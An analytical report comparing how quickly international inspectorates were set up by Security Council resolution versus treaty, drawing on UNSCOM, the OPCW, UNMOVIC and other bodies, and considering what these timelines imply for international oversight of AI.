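# Founding an international oversight body by Security Council resolution or by treaty: how long each takes, and what that means for AI

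## The two routes and how their speed is measured

An international oversight body is an organisation that states create to check, often by sending inspectors, whether governments or companies on their territory keep to agreed rules. States can create one in two ways. On the Council route, the United Nations Security Council adopts a resolution. On the treaty route, states negotiate and sign a text, and then each state ratifies it, which means formally consenting to be legally bound by it. No state has to ratify a Council resolution.

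Both routes have produced working weapons inspectorates. UNSCOM, the commission that disarmed Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, was set up by a Security Council resolution and carried out its first inspection 67 days later. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) was set up by the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that took twelve years to negotiate by some counts and twenty-four by others. Most of the gap between the two bodies is real, but some of it arises because the measurements start at different stages of the process.

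### How the Security Council creates a body

*Chapter V* of the UN Charter covers the Security Council's membership, powers and voting. The Council was designed partly for speed. Under Article 24, UN members give it primary responsibility for peace and security "in order to ensure prompt and effective action". Article 28 requires every Council member to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times, so the Council can meet whenever it needs to.

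The Security Council has fifteen members, of which five are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms, and a retiring member cannot be re-elected immediately. The elected members in 2026 are Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia (Mishra, *Security Council*, 2026). On 1 January 2027, Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago, and Zimbabwe replace Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia (People's Daily Online, *5 countries elected non-permanent members to UN Security Council*, 2026). Because five seats change every January, a sponsor whose draft resolution is delayed past the new year has to seek support from new members.

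Under Article 27, Security Council decisions need nine votes. If a decision is not procedural, those votes must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members", which gives each permanent member a veto. Which decisions count as procedural was once disputed, as Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* explains, and in 1949 the General Assembly recommended a list of questions to treat as procedural. Imposing duties on states is not a procedural decision, so any permanent member can veto a proposal for an inspectorate with binding powers.

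A permanent member's abstention does not block a draft, although "concurring votes", read literally, would require its support. In August 1947 the British representative announced an abstention on the Indonesian question and asked the Council not to treat it as a veto. The Council's Syrian president replied that members who abstain intentionally "are not considered to have cast a veto", and nobody objected. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* reproduces the exchange. The United Nations' *Voting System* describes abstention as an option for a permanent member that has reservations about a draft but does not want to block it.

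If all five permanent members vote in favour, a draft resolution also needs votes from four of the ten elected members. Each permanent member that abstains raises that number by one. Any seven members can also block a draft without a veto by not voting for it.

Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but mainly on decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, which covers peaceful settlement. The duty does not extend to Chapter VII, which contains the Council's coercive powers. A permanent member can therefore veto a binding measure aimed at itself, so the United States or China could veto a Chapter VII resolution creating an inspectorate that would visit its sites.

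A resolution's binding force comes from Article 25 of the UN Charter, in which UN members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". States gave that consent when they joined the UN, so they do not need to ratify what the Council decides. The Council's power to impose measures comes from Chapter VII of the Charter. Under Article 39, it must first determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. The article does not define a threat, so the finding depends on what Council members are willing to vote for. The Council can then decide on measures without armed force under Article 41, such as cutting trade, communications or diplomatic relations, or on military action under Article 42. Under Article 48, it can direct all UN members, or only some of them, to carry out its decisions.

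Article 41 does not list inspection, but its list is open-ended, since the measures "may include" those named. Under Article 29, the Council may establish whatever subsidiary organs it considers necessary for its work. An inspectorate created by the Council route is one of these organs, and a Chapter VII decision obliges states to let its inspectors in.

The Charter requires the Council to involve member states in two cases. Under Article 26, the Council draws up plans for a system to regulate armaments, which it must submit to UN members. Under Article 43, the agreements by which states promise troops to the Council need ratification. Neither article prevents the Council from inspecting a particular country after finding a threat to the peace, but objectors could cite Article 26 if the Council tried to impose a permanent, worldwide control regime by resolution.

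The formal vote is quick. According to Global Issues' *Journey of a Security Council resolution* (2024), the member holding the monthly presidency opens the session and calls for a vote, the delegates raise their hands, and the president reads out the result. Almost all the time needed to pass a resolution goes into securing nine votes and avoiding a veto.

### How a treaty creates a body

A treaty begins when a standing forum or a special conference gives a group of diplomats a mandate, which may allow them to discuss a ban but not to draft one. The negotiations that follow end with adoption, which South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, defines as the formal act that establishes "the form and content of a treaty". The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, dates the adoption of the Chemical Weapons Convention to 3 September 1992.

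The next step is signature. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains that a state which signs subject to ratification signals its intention to join but takes on no positive obligations under the treaty. Until it ratifies, it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993.

The pause between signature and ratification gives governments time to win approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty requires. After a parliamentary vote, the state must still deposit a formal instrument of ratification with the treaty's depositary, often the UN Secretary-General. These steps generally have no deadline, so a signatory can wait for decades without breaking a rule.

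Ratification binds no state until the treaty enters into force, and the negotiators set the condition for that in the text. The chemical convention required 65 ratifications, from any states, plus 180 days, and entered into force on 29 April 1997. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by every state listed in one of its annexes, plus 180 days, and is still not in force. If a treaty has no such clause, all the negotiating states must consent by default. Requiring only a number of ratifications lets willing states go ahead without the reluctant ones. When the treaty lists the states that must ratify, each of them has something close to a Council veto, and can block entry into force by not ratifying, without having to cast a vote.

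Some treaties reduce this delay through provisional application, in which states apply all or part of the text before it enters into force. The *Treaty Handbook* gives the example of a 1994 agreement on the law of the sea, which was to apply provisionally from a set date if it was not yet in force. But a state can usually end provisional application unilaterally.

Once a treaty is in force, its members hold a first conference to get the agency running. The OPCW held its conference from 6 to 23 May 1997. Eighty of the 88 member states at the time elected an executive council, appointed a director-general and approved a budget, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998). Inspectors completed 83 missions between 1 June and the end of the year.

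### Waiting, founding and set-up time

Three measures make the routes comparable:

- **Waiting time** is the time until the states whose consent is indispensable are willing to agree.
- **Founding time** runs from the start of formal drafting or negotiation to the body's legal existence.
- **Set-up time** runs from legal existence to the first inspection or other core task.

Waiting time is the hardest to observe because it often falls within founding time. Diplomats can meet for years while their governments have no intention of settling. The chemical weapons talks went through long stretches like this. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes positions on verification that stayed far apart through the late 1970s and American-Soviet talks that ended without a breakthrough. Agreement came only after a second round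 of bilateral talks and the chemical threat in the Gulf War. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making* (2022), John Walker, a former British arms control official, partly credits the end of the Cold War. A better-run negotiation would probably have saved some of those years, but it could not have ended the Cold War sooner.

The Council route has waiting time too. It just tends to fall before anyone starts drafting, and so it drops out of the count.

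Set-up time can mislead in the opposite direction. The United Nations' *UNSCOM*, a chronology of the commission, dates the founding resolution to 3 April 1991 and the first chemical weapons inspection to 9 June, which gives the 67 days. The OPCW acquired legal existence on 29 April 1997 and was inspecting in June, so its set-up time was about five weeks. The treaty body was faster on this measure because a preparatory commission, an interim body that the signatories set up in 1993, had already spent four years writing procedures, building the organisation and, shortly before entry into force, recruiting and training inspectors. UNSCOM had no such predecessor. For a treaty body, then, much of the practical set-up work happens during founding time, while governments are still ratifying, so a short set-up time is a poor guide to how quickly anyone could build the same agency from nothing.

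The date of legal existence is slightly uncertain. UNODA dates the OPCW's formal establishment to the treaty's entry into force, whereas the OPCW's own first report dates it to the conference in May. This changes the measured time by a few weeks at most, far less than the many years of uncertainty about the start date.

### Where the clock starts

SIPRI dates negotiations on the chemical weapons convention from 1968, when an eighteen-nation UN disarmament committee took up chemical and biological weapons together. The committee soon separated the two and dealt with biological weapons first. Walker counts from the signing of the biological weapons treaty in April 1972 and gives "some twenty years" of discussions and negotiations. UNODA gives twelve years, which implies a start in 1980, when the Geneva disarmament conference set up a working group on chemical weapons.

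Even 1980 is open to challenge as the start of negotiations, because the working group's first mandate was only to prepare for them. The group was to "define, through substantive examination, issues to be dealt with in the negotiations", as quoted in *Genesis and Historical Development* by India's chemical weapons authority, NACWC. It received the task of elaborating the ban itself only in 1984, according to an OPCW fact sheet (2020). SIPRI also dates agreement on the basic structure of a preliminary draft to that year.

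| Start of the count | Source | Years to the agreed text (September 1992) | Years to entry into force (April 1997) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First talks, 1968 | SIPRI | 24 | 29 |
| Biological weapons treaty signed, April 1972 | Walker | 20 | 25 |
| Working group set up, 1980 | UNODA | 12 | 17 |
| Group told to elaborate the ban, 1984 | OPCW | 8 | 13 |

Depending on the dates used, the same treaty therefore took anywhere from 8 to 29 years, and none of these figures is wrong. Counting from 1968 is the least useful way to judge the treaty procedure itself, because it includes years in which governments had deliberately put chemical weapons second. The choice between 1980 and 1984 is closer. A strict reading of "formal drafting" favours 1984, but a group with a mandate was at work from 1980, defining the issues, which any new negotiation would also have to do. Counting from 1980 gives a founding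 time of about 17 years, with 13 as a defensible lower figure.

The 24 years for the convention and the 67 days for UNSCOM are not comparable. The 24 years include waiting and negotiation but not ratification or set-up, while the 67 days cover only set-up. Timing UNSCOM from as early a point as SIPRI uses for the convention might mean starting in 1984, when, as SIPRI notes, it became clear that Iraq was systematically using chemical agents against Iran. The resolution would then have taken seven years. The Council route would still be much faster, but by a factor of three or four instead of more than a hundred.

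The difference between these measures matters in practice for AI. Many current forecasts put AI systems that outperform human experts only a few years away, while the shortest time to entry into force in the table is 13 years. The Council could in principle act within weeks, but Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) judges that its engagement with AI and other new technologies so far "remains limited, fragmented, and politically contested".

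## From resolution to first inspection: UNSCOM in 1991

On 3 April 1991 the Security Council adopted resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms for formally ending the war over Kuwait. Section C required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, under international supervision. The Council gave the nuclear part to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked agency that already inspected declared nuclear sites in Iraq. No international inspectorate existed for chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles, so the Council ordered a new special commission, UNSCOM, for those.

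### From the end of the fighting to the vote

The coalition suspended its offensive on 28 February, the date Iraq's ambassador gave the Council just before the vote (UN Security Council, *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Eighty-First Meeting*, 1991). The Council adopted the resolution 34 days after the fighting ended.

Some of the thinking behind resolution 687 predated the ceasefire. In ADST's *The 1991 Iraq War* (2015), an oral history, Thomas Pickering, then US ambassador to the UN, recalls working out with a policy planner, Peter Fromuth, what Washington should demand if anyone negotiated an Iraqi withdrawal. They modelled their plan on the first Sinai disengagement between Egypt and Israel. UN forces would hold a zone reaching up to 200 miles into Iraq, and Iraq would accept limits on tanks, artillery and anti-aircraft weapons in further bands beyond it.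 The US military blocked the plan's use to end the war, but Pickering thinks some of it anticipated the resolution. The plan dealt with territory and conventional forces, so it is only weak evidence that anyone had designed UNSCOM itself before the ceasefire.

In March the pressure for speed came mainly from Washington, which wanted its troops out of Iraq and pushed its own delegation hard for a quick vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Issues Strict Terms as It Votes Formal End to Iraq War* (1991). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union got the other members to take up the ceasefire before a French proposal on the repression of Iraqi civilians. The Soviet Union won a late change to the missile clause, which let Iraq keep missiles with a range below 150 kilometres. The resolution was about 3,900 words long, the longest the Council had adopted, and also covered the border,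 reparations and sanctions.

Twelve Council members voted for the resolution, including all five permanent members, which was three more votes than it needed. Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. Despite the haste, Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM, found the inspectors' mandate "surprisingly clear", as he said in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Rolf Ekeus* (1998). He made an exception for the missile clause, which banned production of the longer-range missiles but not missile research. He attributed this to a compromise among Council members.

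The 34 days cover drafting and bargaining over the text but leave out most of the waiting time. The Council had been dealing with Iraq since the invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and by the end of that November it had passed twelve resolutions on the crisis, the last of which authorised force. Before that vote, Pickering says in the ADST interview, Secretary of State James Baker had met almost all the foreign ministers of the Council's members, and President George Bush had telephoned many of them himself. China abstained on that resolution but later voted for resolution 687. The Council ordered the inspectorate eight months after the invasion, with a war in between.

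### The first 67 days

Most of the dates in the table come from UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. The dates for the Council's acceptance of the plan and the appointment of members come from an UNSCOM fact page, *United Nations Special Commission*.

| Date | Step | Days from resolution 687 |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 1991 | Coalition suspends its offensive | −34 |
| 3 April | Council adopts resolution 687 | 0 |
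| 6 April | Iraq accepts the resolution | 3 |
| 18 April | Iraq submits its first weapons declaration | 15 |
| 19 April | Council accepts the Secretary-General's plan for UNSCOM | 16 |
| 1 May | Secretary-General appoints the members | 28 |
| 14 May | Exchange of letters on access and immunities takes effect | 41 |
| Mid-May | IAEA begins its first nuclear inspection | about 42 |
| 17 May | Secretary-General submits a plan for the disarmament work | 44 |
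| 9 June | UNSCOM begins its first chemical weapons inspection | 67 |
| 17 June | Council adopts resolution 699 on authority and costs | 75 |
| 30 June | UNSCOM begins its first missile inspection | 88 |
| 2 August | First biological inspection team is at work | 121 |
| 11 October | Resolution 715 approves the long-term monitoring plan | 191 |
| 26 November 1993 | Iraq accepts resolution 715 | 968 |

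The first step resembled a ratification. Under paragraph 33 of the resolution, the formal ceasefire would start only once Iraq had officially notified the Council that it accepted the terms. Before the vote, Iraq's ambassador said that he did not know what his government would do and that he would advise it that this was "a very bad resolution". Three days after the vote, Iraq accepted without conditions. Its National Assembly approved the resolution the same day, and its Revolutionary Command Council made the decision binding in Iraqi law, according to letters in the Security Council's record of decisions. On 11 April the Council's president confirmed that the ceasefire was in effect.

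The inspections did not legally depend on Iraq's acceptance of the resolution, because the Council had acted under Chapter VII. Ekéus described the acceptance as a second layer on top of Iraq's existing duty to comply, which made the resolution somewhat like a contract. He thought this also had a drawback, because it made the rules harder for the Council to change later.

The Secretary-General submitted the plan for the commission to the Council on 18 April, and the Council accepted it the next day. Some chronologies date UNSCOM's creation to 19 April, because the resolution had only required the Secretary-General to propose such a body. Using that date shortens the set-up time to 51 days. If drafting began when the fighting stopped, it also lengthens the founding time from 34 days to 50, which leaves the total unchanged at 101 days.

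Ekéus became executive chairman in April. On 1 May the Secretary-General appointed twenty other members from twenty countries, including the Council's five permanent members. They were diplomats and arms control experts who met in full session only about twice a year. As executive chairman, Ekéus could decide on operations himself, which was faster than negotiating each decision among 21 people.

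Resolution 687 gave UNSCOM the right to inspect but did not settle how its inspectors would enter Iraq, what they could copy or photograph, or whether Iraqi courts could try them. One of the commission's first tasks was to draft an exchange of letters with Iraq on these points. The letters let inspectors move around the country without notice, enter any site above or below ground, interview people, copy records, and take samples out of Iraq for analysis. Iraq also had to house the commission free of charge and protect its staff. The letters relied on two existing UN conventions, from 1946 and 1947, for privileges and immunities, so no new rules had to be written. UNSCOM's chronology dates the letters' entry into force to 14 May, while the *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, dates their final form to 18 May.

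The IAEA's first team started work about a day after the letters took effect, and UNSCOM's first team started about 25 days later. That gap is a rough measure of how much time an existing agency saved in 1991. It is smaller than one might expect, but it probably understates the advantage because UNSCOM also drew on people and methods that others had already prepared.

UNSCOM was still small on 9 June. A few UN secretariat officials, most of them from the disarmament department, had formed its first staff group right after the resolution. In the early months the New York headquarters had no more than a dozen officers and experts, according to UNMOVIC, and the field office in Bahrain, where teams assembled and trained, opened only that summer. The commission had generic inspection plans but no detailed procedures. The first teams wrote these procedures as they worked, and later teams used them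 as templates.

The first inspections were also the easier ones. Resolution 687 had given Iraq 15 days to declare what it held. On 18 April Iraq declared some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles, and on 16 May it submitted a revised declaration that added more chemical weapons. In the summer of 1991 the inspectors mainly visited sites that Iraq had named, to identify and count what was there. The 67 days are therefore the time it took for a small team to first visit declared sites. It took longer to build an inspectorate that could search for what a government was hiding.

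Several steps ran in parallel or out of order. The IAEA's first inspection began before the Secretary-General had submitted the plan for the disarmament work, and UNSCOM's first inspection began eight days before the Council adopted resolution 699. In that resolution the Council confirmed both bodies' continuing authority to carry out the work, encouraged governments to contribute in cash and in kind, and made Iraq liable for the costs. UNSCOM could therefore send inspectors before its funding was settled, while a treaty body usually needs a budget and procedures first.

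### What removed the usual delays

Iraq consented quickly because it was under military and economic pressure. Coalition forces held about a fifth of the country in early April, and Pickering told the Council that they would withdraw only after Iraq had accepted the resolution and UN observers had deployed. Trade sanctions also remained in force, and the resolution made Iraq's right to export oil depend on the surrender of its weapons. No state with a leading AI industry is under comparable pressure.

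The sanctions also shaped what the organisers expected of UNSCOM. Ekéus recalled in the Yale-UN Oral History Project interview that "everyone took it for granted" that Iraq would make what looked like a minor sacrifice in return for its oil income. The people in charge saw the job as technical, and he expected it to take six months. UNSCOM lasted until December 1999. But the mistaken forecast may well have helped it start quickly, because a body that its founders expect to be small and temporary is easier to staff with borrowed people and to run without a settled budget.

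UNSCOM's second advantage came from the treaty route. By the spring of 1991, diplomats in Geneva had been working on a chemical weapons ban for about eleven years, counting from 1980. Ekéus arrived there in 1983 as Sweden's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, chaired the chemical weapons negotiations in 1984 and 1987, and coordinated the subject for a group of mostly non-aligned countries from 1983 to 1989. Reports from the time confirm both terms as chair. *Conference on Disarmament ends work for 1984* covers the first, and Peace Magazine's *Preventing Chemical Warfare* describes him speaking as chairman at a UN forum in October 1987.

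He said the UN chose him because of this background. It wanted a weapons specialist from a country that had not been at the front of the coalition. Sweden had sent a field hospital, and few others fitted the description.

The rest of the staff had similar backgrounds. UNMOVIC reports that UNSCOM recruited its inspectors mainly from the national experts who advised delegations at the Geneva talks, and from leading defence laboratories. Some governments had also run mock inspections at short notice to prepare for the chemical convention. UNSCOM learned from these, from UN missions that had investigated the use of chemical weapons in the Iran-Iraq war between 1984 and 1988, and from the IAEA's routine inspections. Some of the time spent on the chemical convention therefore also helped prepare UNSCOM, although nobody had intended it to, and a timeline that starts on 3 April 1991 leaves out all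 of this preparation.

The areas with the most prior work were inspected first, which fits this account. Nuclear inspectors, who already had an agency behind them, began after about 42 days. Chemical inspectors, who had a nearly finished treaty to draw on, began after 67. The missile team began after 88 days, and the biological team was at work by day 121, in a field where the existing treaty had no inspection system. Four cases are too few to settle the matter. Another plausible explanation for the biological team's later start is that Iraq had declared that it had no biological weapons programme, so the team had no list of declared weapons sites to start from.

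The UN had some people and logistics to offer, but not the aircraft, laboratories, bomb disposal teams, secure radios or specialised doctors that the job required. Member states lent these, usually free of charge, and two also shared satellite and aerial images. Most of the specialists came on contracts under which their own governments kept paying their salaries, while UNSCOM paid for travel and daily expenses. This spared the commission the months that an international organisation normally spends advertising posts and hiring. UNMOVIC credits the early availability of these assets and services for UNSCOM's quick start.

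UNSCOM spent roughly $25–30 million a year in cash. According to its fact page, governments' contributions in kind were worth about twice that, which implies another $50–60 million a year, or around two thirds of UNSCOM's total resources. By the end of 1999, more than a thousand people from over 40 countries had served on inspection teams. The arrangement was quick because a few governments already had the equipment and wanted the inspections to happen. It also made UNSCOM dependent on those governments, since few states could provide surveillance aircraft or suitable laboratories.

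The money was slow to arrive. The Secretary-General proposed charging member states as the UN does for its regular work, but some states objected. The Council also kept the question from the General Assembly, which normally handles UN finances. Making Iraq liable for the costs settled who should pay but produced no cash. In July 1991 the Secretary-General reported on ways of raising the money, and the chosen method was to take a share of Iraqi oil sales. For five years, Iraq refused to sell oil on those terms.

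Frozen Iraqi assets and voluntary contributions filled much of the gap. The account through which UNSCOM received the assets dates from a 1992 resolution, so it cannot have paid for the first inspections, which went ahead before the commission had any lasting source of income. Starting without one later put its work at risk. In October 1996, Ekéus warned the Council that UNSCOM would have to begin closing down its work in Iraq the following January unless oil money arrived. Iraqi exports resumed that December, and the commission's share of the proceeds kept it going.

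### Long-term monitoring took until late 1993

Resolution 687 required UNSCOM to find and destroy Iraq's weapons and to make sure that Iraq did not build new ones. The second job went much more slowly. It meant monitoring civilian industry indefinitely, and Ekéus gave the example of a compound that can be used in pesticides or nerve agents. This job is the closer parallel to AI oversight, which would also have to monitor equipment with ordinary commercial uses.

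The Council still acted fairly quickly. UNSCOM and the IAEA each prepared a monitoring plan, and the Council unanimously approved both in resolution 715 on 11 October 1991, 191 days after resolution 687. The plans took legal effect at once. They required Iraq to report regularly on military and civilian sites, materials and activities that could serve a weapons programme, and allowed inspectors to inspect any of them at any time.

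Iraq called the monitoring plans unlawful and said it was not ready to comply. It still rejected any obligation under resolution 715 when a special mission visited Baghdad in early 1992, and it first declared its non-nuclear activities for monitoring only in late June 1992, more than eight months after the vote. According to UNSCOM's chronology, Iraq formally accepted the resolution on 26 November 1993. That was 777 days after resolution 715 and 968 days after resolution 687.

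UNSCOM did a good deal of preparatory work but was "in no position to initiate its plan" until Iraq acknowledged the resolution (United Nations, 1994). A monitoring system needs regular declarations from the inspected state, cameras and sensors in its factories, and staff based permanently in the country. A government that refuses to take part can hold up all of these, even when the Council has made them compulsory.

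The work sped up as soon as Iraq accepted. UNSCOM moved most of its resources to monitoring and added staff in New York to prevent shortages from causing delays. According to the same United Nations report, there were 44 inspections in the 30 months to November 1993 and 29 more, some still under way, in the next ten months. The monthly rate roughly doubled, from about 1.5 to 2.9. The monitoring centre in Baghdad opened in 1994.

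Iraq accepted resolution 687 in three days but took more than two years to accept resolution 715. Both resolutions were binding and had the support of all the permanent members, and sanctions were in force throughout. The likeliest reason for the difference is that in April 1991 Iraq had foreign troops on its soil and needed a formal ceasefire to get them to leave. By October it no longer had that reason to accept. If this is right, sanctions and a unanimous Council were not enough on their own to get a reluctant government to cooperate quickly.

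Resolution 715 also called for a system to track sales to Iraq of goods with both civilian and military uses. This part of the monitoring took even longer to set up, and it needed other countries to act too. Iraq would give notice of its planned imports, exporting countries would report their contracts and shipments, and inspectors would check and tag the goods at their destination. The Council approved the system in March 1996, again unanimously and under Chapter VII, so the duty to report applied to every state. It began operating on 1 October 1996, almost five years after the Council asked for it.

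## How fast other Security Council bodies started work

UNSCOM was unusually fast, starting work in two months. Of five other bodies that the Security Council created or authorised, only the mechanism that investigated chemical attacks in Syria started in a similar time. The other four took more than a year. Based on this record, planners would be safer assuming one to three years of set-up time than two months.

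The table gives each body's set-up time. Bodies other than inspectorates have no exact equivalent of a first inspection, so their figures depend on the milestone used.

| Body | Founding resolution | First core task | Days | Main causes of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM (Iraq) | 3 April 1991 | First chemical weapons inspection, 9 June 1991 | 67 | Staffing and terms of access |
| Syria chemical attacks mechanism | 7 August 2015 | Start of full operations, 13 November 2015 | 98 | Terms of reference and recruitment |
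| Gaza stabilisation force | 17 November 2025 | First troops, due by about 1 February 2027 | About 441, if on schedule | Disputes over Hamas's disarmament and Israel's withdrawal |
| Counter-terrorism directorate | 26 March 2004 | Declared operational, 15 December 2005 | 629 | Slow organisation and staffing |
| UNMOVIC (Iraq) | 17 December 1999 | First inspection, 27 November 2002 | 1,076 | Iraq's refusal to admit inspectors |
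| Yugoslavia tribunal | 25 May 1993 | First trial, 7 May 1996 | 1,078 | Short-term funding, no prosecutor, few suspects in custody |

### Bodies that could not get in

UNMOVIC is the closest comparison with UNSCOM, because it took over the same job in the same country. UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and Iraq would not let them back. The Council then spent a year agreeing on a replacement. According to the Washington Institute, a US think tank, the talks centred on a British-Dutch proposal, which the United States helped to soften to meet French and Russian concerns. France, Russia and China still abstained on resolution 1284, which created UNMOVIC and gave the Council much more say in its management than it had in UNSCOM's.

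The Council's closer control over UNMOVIC slowed the first appointment. The Secretary-General nominated Rolf Ekéus, who had led UNSCOM, as chairman, but the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 January 2000 from the Secretary-General* (2000) records that the Council reached "no consensus on his nomination". Members agreed instead on Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. UNMOVIC's *Executive Chairman* gives his start date as 1 March 2000, which was 75 days after the resolution. UNSCOM had carried out its first inspection within 75 days of its own founding resolution.

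The Council approved an organisational plan in April, and 44 people took a first training course that summer. On 28 August, 255 days after the resolution, UNMOVIC's *Second quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2000) stated that the commission "could plan and commence" preparatory activities in Iraq. Blix had first written that it was "now in a position to start". The Arms Control Association's *UNMOVIC Releases Modified Readiness Report* says the American, Russian, Chinese and French members of his advisory board proposed the weaker wording, apparently because the original would have forced a divided Council to return to the question of Iraq before it was ready. On 31 August UNMOVIC announced that it could already undertake some inspections.

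Although UNMOVIC was ready, it could not start inspections while Iraq rejected the resolution. Iraq held out for another 749 days, about 70% of the whole delay, and gave way on 16 September 2002, when the United States was threatening war. The Council spent the next 53 days negotiating resolution 1441, which strengthened the inspectors' powers and gave them 45 days to resume work. They resumed after 19 days, with a first team of only eleven members. By then UNMOVIC had 73 professional staff at headquarters and 267 trained experts on call, according to its *Eleventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002).

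UNMOVIC's experience suggests that a Council inspectorate with trained staff can start within three weeks of a resolution if the inspected state agrees to admit it. Building the staff took UNMOVIC more than eight months, about four times as long as UNSCOM took to begin its first inspection. UNMOVIC hired its personnel as UN employees, whereas UNSCOM had borrowed them from governments, which probably explains some of the difference. UNMOVIC also had less reason to hurry, because Iraq was not going to admit it.

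The Gaza force, the most recent case, has met a similar obstacle. It is a looser comparison because it is a multinational force for securing territory. The Council authorised it in November 2025 through resolution 2803, with Russia and China abstaining. The force was part of President Donald Trump's plan to end the war between Israel and Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that governed Gaza. Trump had announced the plan only that September, so the force was founded quickly. Deployment then stalled over disputes including Hamas's disarmament and the withdrawal of Israeli troops, according to Xinhua's *Gaza stabilization force to deploy 500 troops in 60 days, commander says* (2026).

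Israel controls the area where the force will deploy. In July 2026 its security cabinet cleared a legal path for troops from "friendly countries" such as Uganda and Morocco, according to Reuters' *Israel to allow international force into Gaza under Trump ceasefire plan* (2026). The cabinet approved a first pilot deployment on 29 November, more than a year after the resolution. Four days later the force's American commander, Jasper Jeffers, announced that up to 500 personnel would enter within 60 days. He said that meeting the deadline was "not a critical factor", according to Geo News' *Int'l force for Gaza says aims to deploy up to 500 troops* (2026).

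Israel has also tried to narrow the force's task. Its foreign ministry described disarming Hamas as the force's sole mission, but the Council's mandate also covers securing borders, protecting aid and training a Palestinian police force (Cornwell, 2026, *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says*). The delay leaves the force less time to operate, because resolution 2803 authorises it only until the end of 2027. If the first troops arrive on schedule, well over half of the authorised period will already have passed.

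### Bodies that had to be built from nothing

The Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) is direct evidence that the Council has chosen a resolution over a treaty for speed. ICTY's first annual report, *Report of the International Tribunal for the Prosecution of Persons Responsible* (1994), explains that a treaty might have taken many years to be fully ratified, and that nobody could have forced the states concerned to ratify it. The Council agreed in principle on a tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia on 22 February 1993. It asked the Secretary-General for a draft statute within 60 days and unanimously adopted the statute on 25 May, so founding took 92 days.

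The set-up was much slower. When the eleven judges first met in The Hague that November, they had a meeting room and three other rooms on loan, two lawyers from the UN secretariat and four secretaries on short contracts. The General Assembly controlled the budget, and in December it authorised $5.6 million for only six months, so the tribunal could not sign a long lease, offer experienced staff longer contracts or buy the equipment it needed for investigations. A further $5.4 million followed in April 1994, with permission to make longer commitments, and the tribunal signed a lease on its premises in July.

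The Yugoslavia tribunal began without a prosecutor. The Council chose one in October 1993, but he could not start until February 1994 and then withdrew. His successor, Richard Goldstone, was appointed on 8 July 1994, 409 days after the founding resolution. Only the prosecutor could start a case under the tribunal's statute, although an acting deputy did much of the preparation. The judges used the time to write 125 rules of procedure and evidence in less than four months. The Nuremberg tribunal, which tried leading Nazis after the Second World War, had eleven rules.

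The tribunal's investigators were in the field by late July 1994, about 14 months after the resolution. Their work is closer to an inspection than a trial is, so counting to the first trial makes the tribunal look slow beside an inspectorate. The first indictment followed on 7 November 1994, 531 days after the resolution, according to ICTY's *Legacy website of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia*. A trial also needed a defendant in custody, and the tribunal had no police force. The first man it indicted, Dragan Nikolić, stayed free until 2000. German police had arrested Duško Tadić, the first to stand trial. Chapter VII obliged every state to cooperate, yet the last of the 161 people indicted was not caught until July 2011.

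The Counter-Terrorism Executive Directorate took 629 days to start work, even though it had no hostile government to deal with. On 28 September 2001, after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Council adopted resolution 1373, which imposed counter-terrorism duties on every state and gave a committee of Council members the job of monitoring compliance. In March 2004 the Council created the directorate as the committee's professional staff. Security Council Report's *December 2005 Monthly Forecast* (2005) describes a "long delay" in setting up the directorate's organisational structure.

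The directorate had all its staff by 6 September 2005, and the committee and the Secretary-General declared it operational 100 days later. In the meantime, the committee still had to settle, among other things, the role of the directorate's human rights expert. The formal date somewhat overstates the delay, because the staff had already begun work. Even so, the Council had to postpone its first full review of the directorate by a year. Counting from resolution 1373, which would give more than four years, would be misleading because the committee was active throughout with a smaller support staff.

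The directorate is probably the most useful case in the table for AI, because it is the only body there with a worldwide remit. Because of that scope, some states worried that the Council was imposing a body with "unprecedented responsibility", according to Security Council Report's *December 2006 Monthly Forecast* (2006), and partly for that reason the Council gave it an initial term that ended in 2007. The directorate monitored states largely through their written reports and through visits that each government had to be ready to host. It had planned two visits for the end of 2005, but the Philippines was not ready, which left only Algeria. An AI inspectorate that depended on invitations would struggle to check a reluctant government.

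### Why the Syria mechanism started quickly

The Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, had a narrower job. The Council unanimously created it on 7 August 2015 to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. An OPCW fact-finding mission was already establishing whether attacks had taken place, but it did not assign responsibility. The Secretary-General and the Council took 34 days and two sets of proposals to agree on the mechanism's terms of reference, and its three leaders were in place two weeks later.

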